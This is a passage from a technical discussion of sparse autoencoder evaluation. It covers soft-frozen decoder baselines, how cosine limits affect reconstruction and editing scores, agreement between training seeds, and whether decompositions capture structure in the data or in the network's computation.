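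Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen baseline after watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, it explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions had barely changed. They suspected that SAEs reconstruct well by making small adjustments to random directions. They also calculated that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

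That calculation concerns an exact match. A direction at the limit has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any direction of length 1 at right angles to it. Training can choose u freely. If u is a feature, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.09.

Several such latents can share a feature, and their random parts then partly cancel. If n latents with unrelated starts all turn towards the same feature, and their scores minimise the residual, they reproduce this share of its squared length:

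0.36n / (0.36n + 0.64)

One latent reproduces 36%, four reproduce 69% and ten reproduce 85%. This could explain how the soft-frozen SAE reconstructs so well with 160 active latents. This baseline can therefore represent each feature by using several poorly aimed latents, so it is not a random dictionary.

Tightening the cosine limit to 0.9 and 0.95 shrank the learned part from 0.6 to 0.44 and 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.734 and 0.691, but the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. The editing score therefore changes little with how well individual directions match features. These results do not show that random directions are enough, because even a learned part of 0.31 is more than three times the best match expected by chance.

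A high score is evidence that an SAE found real features only to the extent that an SAE that found none would score lower. If both would score about the same, the score is not evidence either way. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

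### Agreement between training runs

Frozen decoders would fail a test of agreement between seeds, because two dictionaries of unrelated random directions agree only by chance. Two soft-frozen latents that turn towards the same feature from unrelated starts have a cosine of only 0.6² = 0.36, since each has a component of 0.6 along that feature. The matched latents of Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.81. If those SAEs also started from unrelated directions, each latent in a typical pair must have a component of at least 0.9 along a shared learned direction, which leaves at most 0.44 along its starting direction. Training had therefore moved these latents well past the soft-frozen limit, which counts against the idea that fully trained SAEs stay close to their random starts.

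Agreement is still far from complete, especially on when latents fire. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the starting point among the known problems of SAEs, citing Paulo and Belrose's "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" (2025).

Two different lists of a network's features can both be correct if they are incomplete. If a network has 16,384 features and each SAE learns a random 4,096 of them, two SAEs will share only about 25% of their latents, even if every latent is correct. Feature splitting in only one of the SAEs also reduces the overlap. Disagreement about frequent features is more worrying, because SAEs tend to learn those first and two good SAEs should both contain them.

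Agreement between runs does not prove that a component is real. PCA has no random start, so it returns the same wave-shaped components every time it is run on the same smooth data. Agreement shows that the data and the method together determine a component, and the method may contribute more than the data.

### Structure in the data and structure in the network

Bushnaq and colleagues argued in 2025 that a decomposition may find structure in the data instead of in the network's computation. In the random transformers, for example, regularities in the text produce regularities in the activations even though the weights are random, and a decomposition receives only the activations.

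A trained network can have the same problem. Suppose "French" and "law" have perpendicular directions, each occurs rarely and independently, and every later layer uses only their sum. An SAE could recover both directions perfectly and pass an injection test with a gain of 1 and no leakage. But the later layers don't distinguish French at 1 from law at 1, and no analysis of activations at this layer alone could reveal that.

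This matters less to someone using an SAE to find patterns in a collection of texts, who wants structure in the data, than to someone trying to explain or change a model's behaviour, who needs to know what the model uses. There is some reason to expect the structure in the data to overlap with what the model uses, because training rewards a language model for using regularities in text. The rise in entropy across the layers of trained models suggests that their latents reflect at least some of what training added.

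Intervening on the network is a more direct check. In the example, replacing French with law would leave the output unchanged, which would expose the problem. But the soft-frozen decoder scored as well on causal editing as full training did, so a successful intervention doesn't show that a latent's direction is right. Interventions also need a null test. In the first-letter experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers ran one by removing the letter's direction from a latent before ablating that latent.
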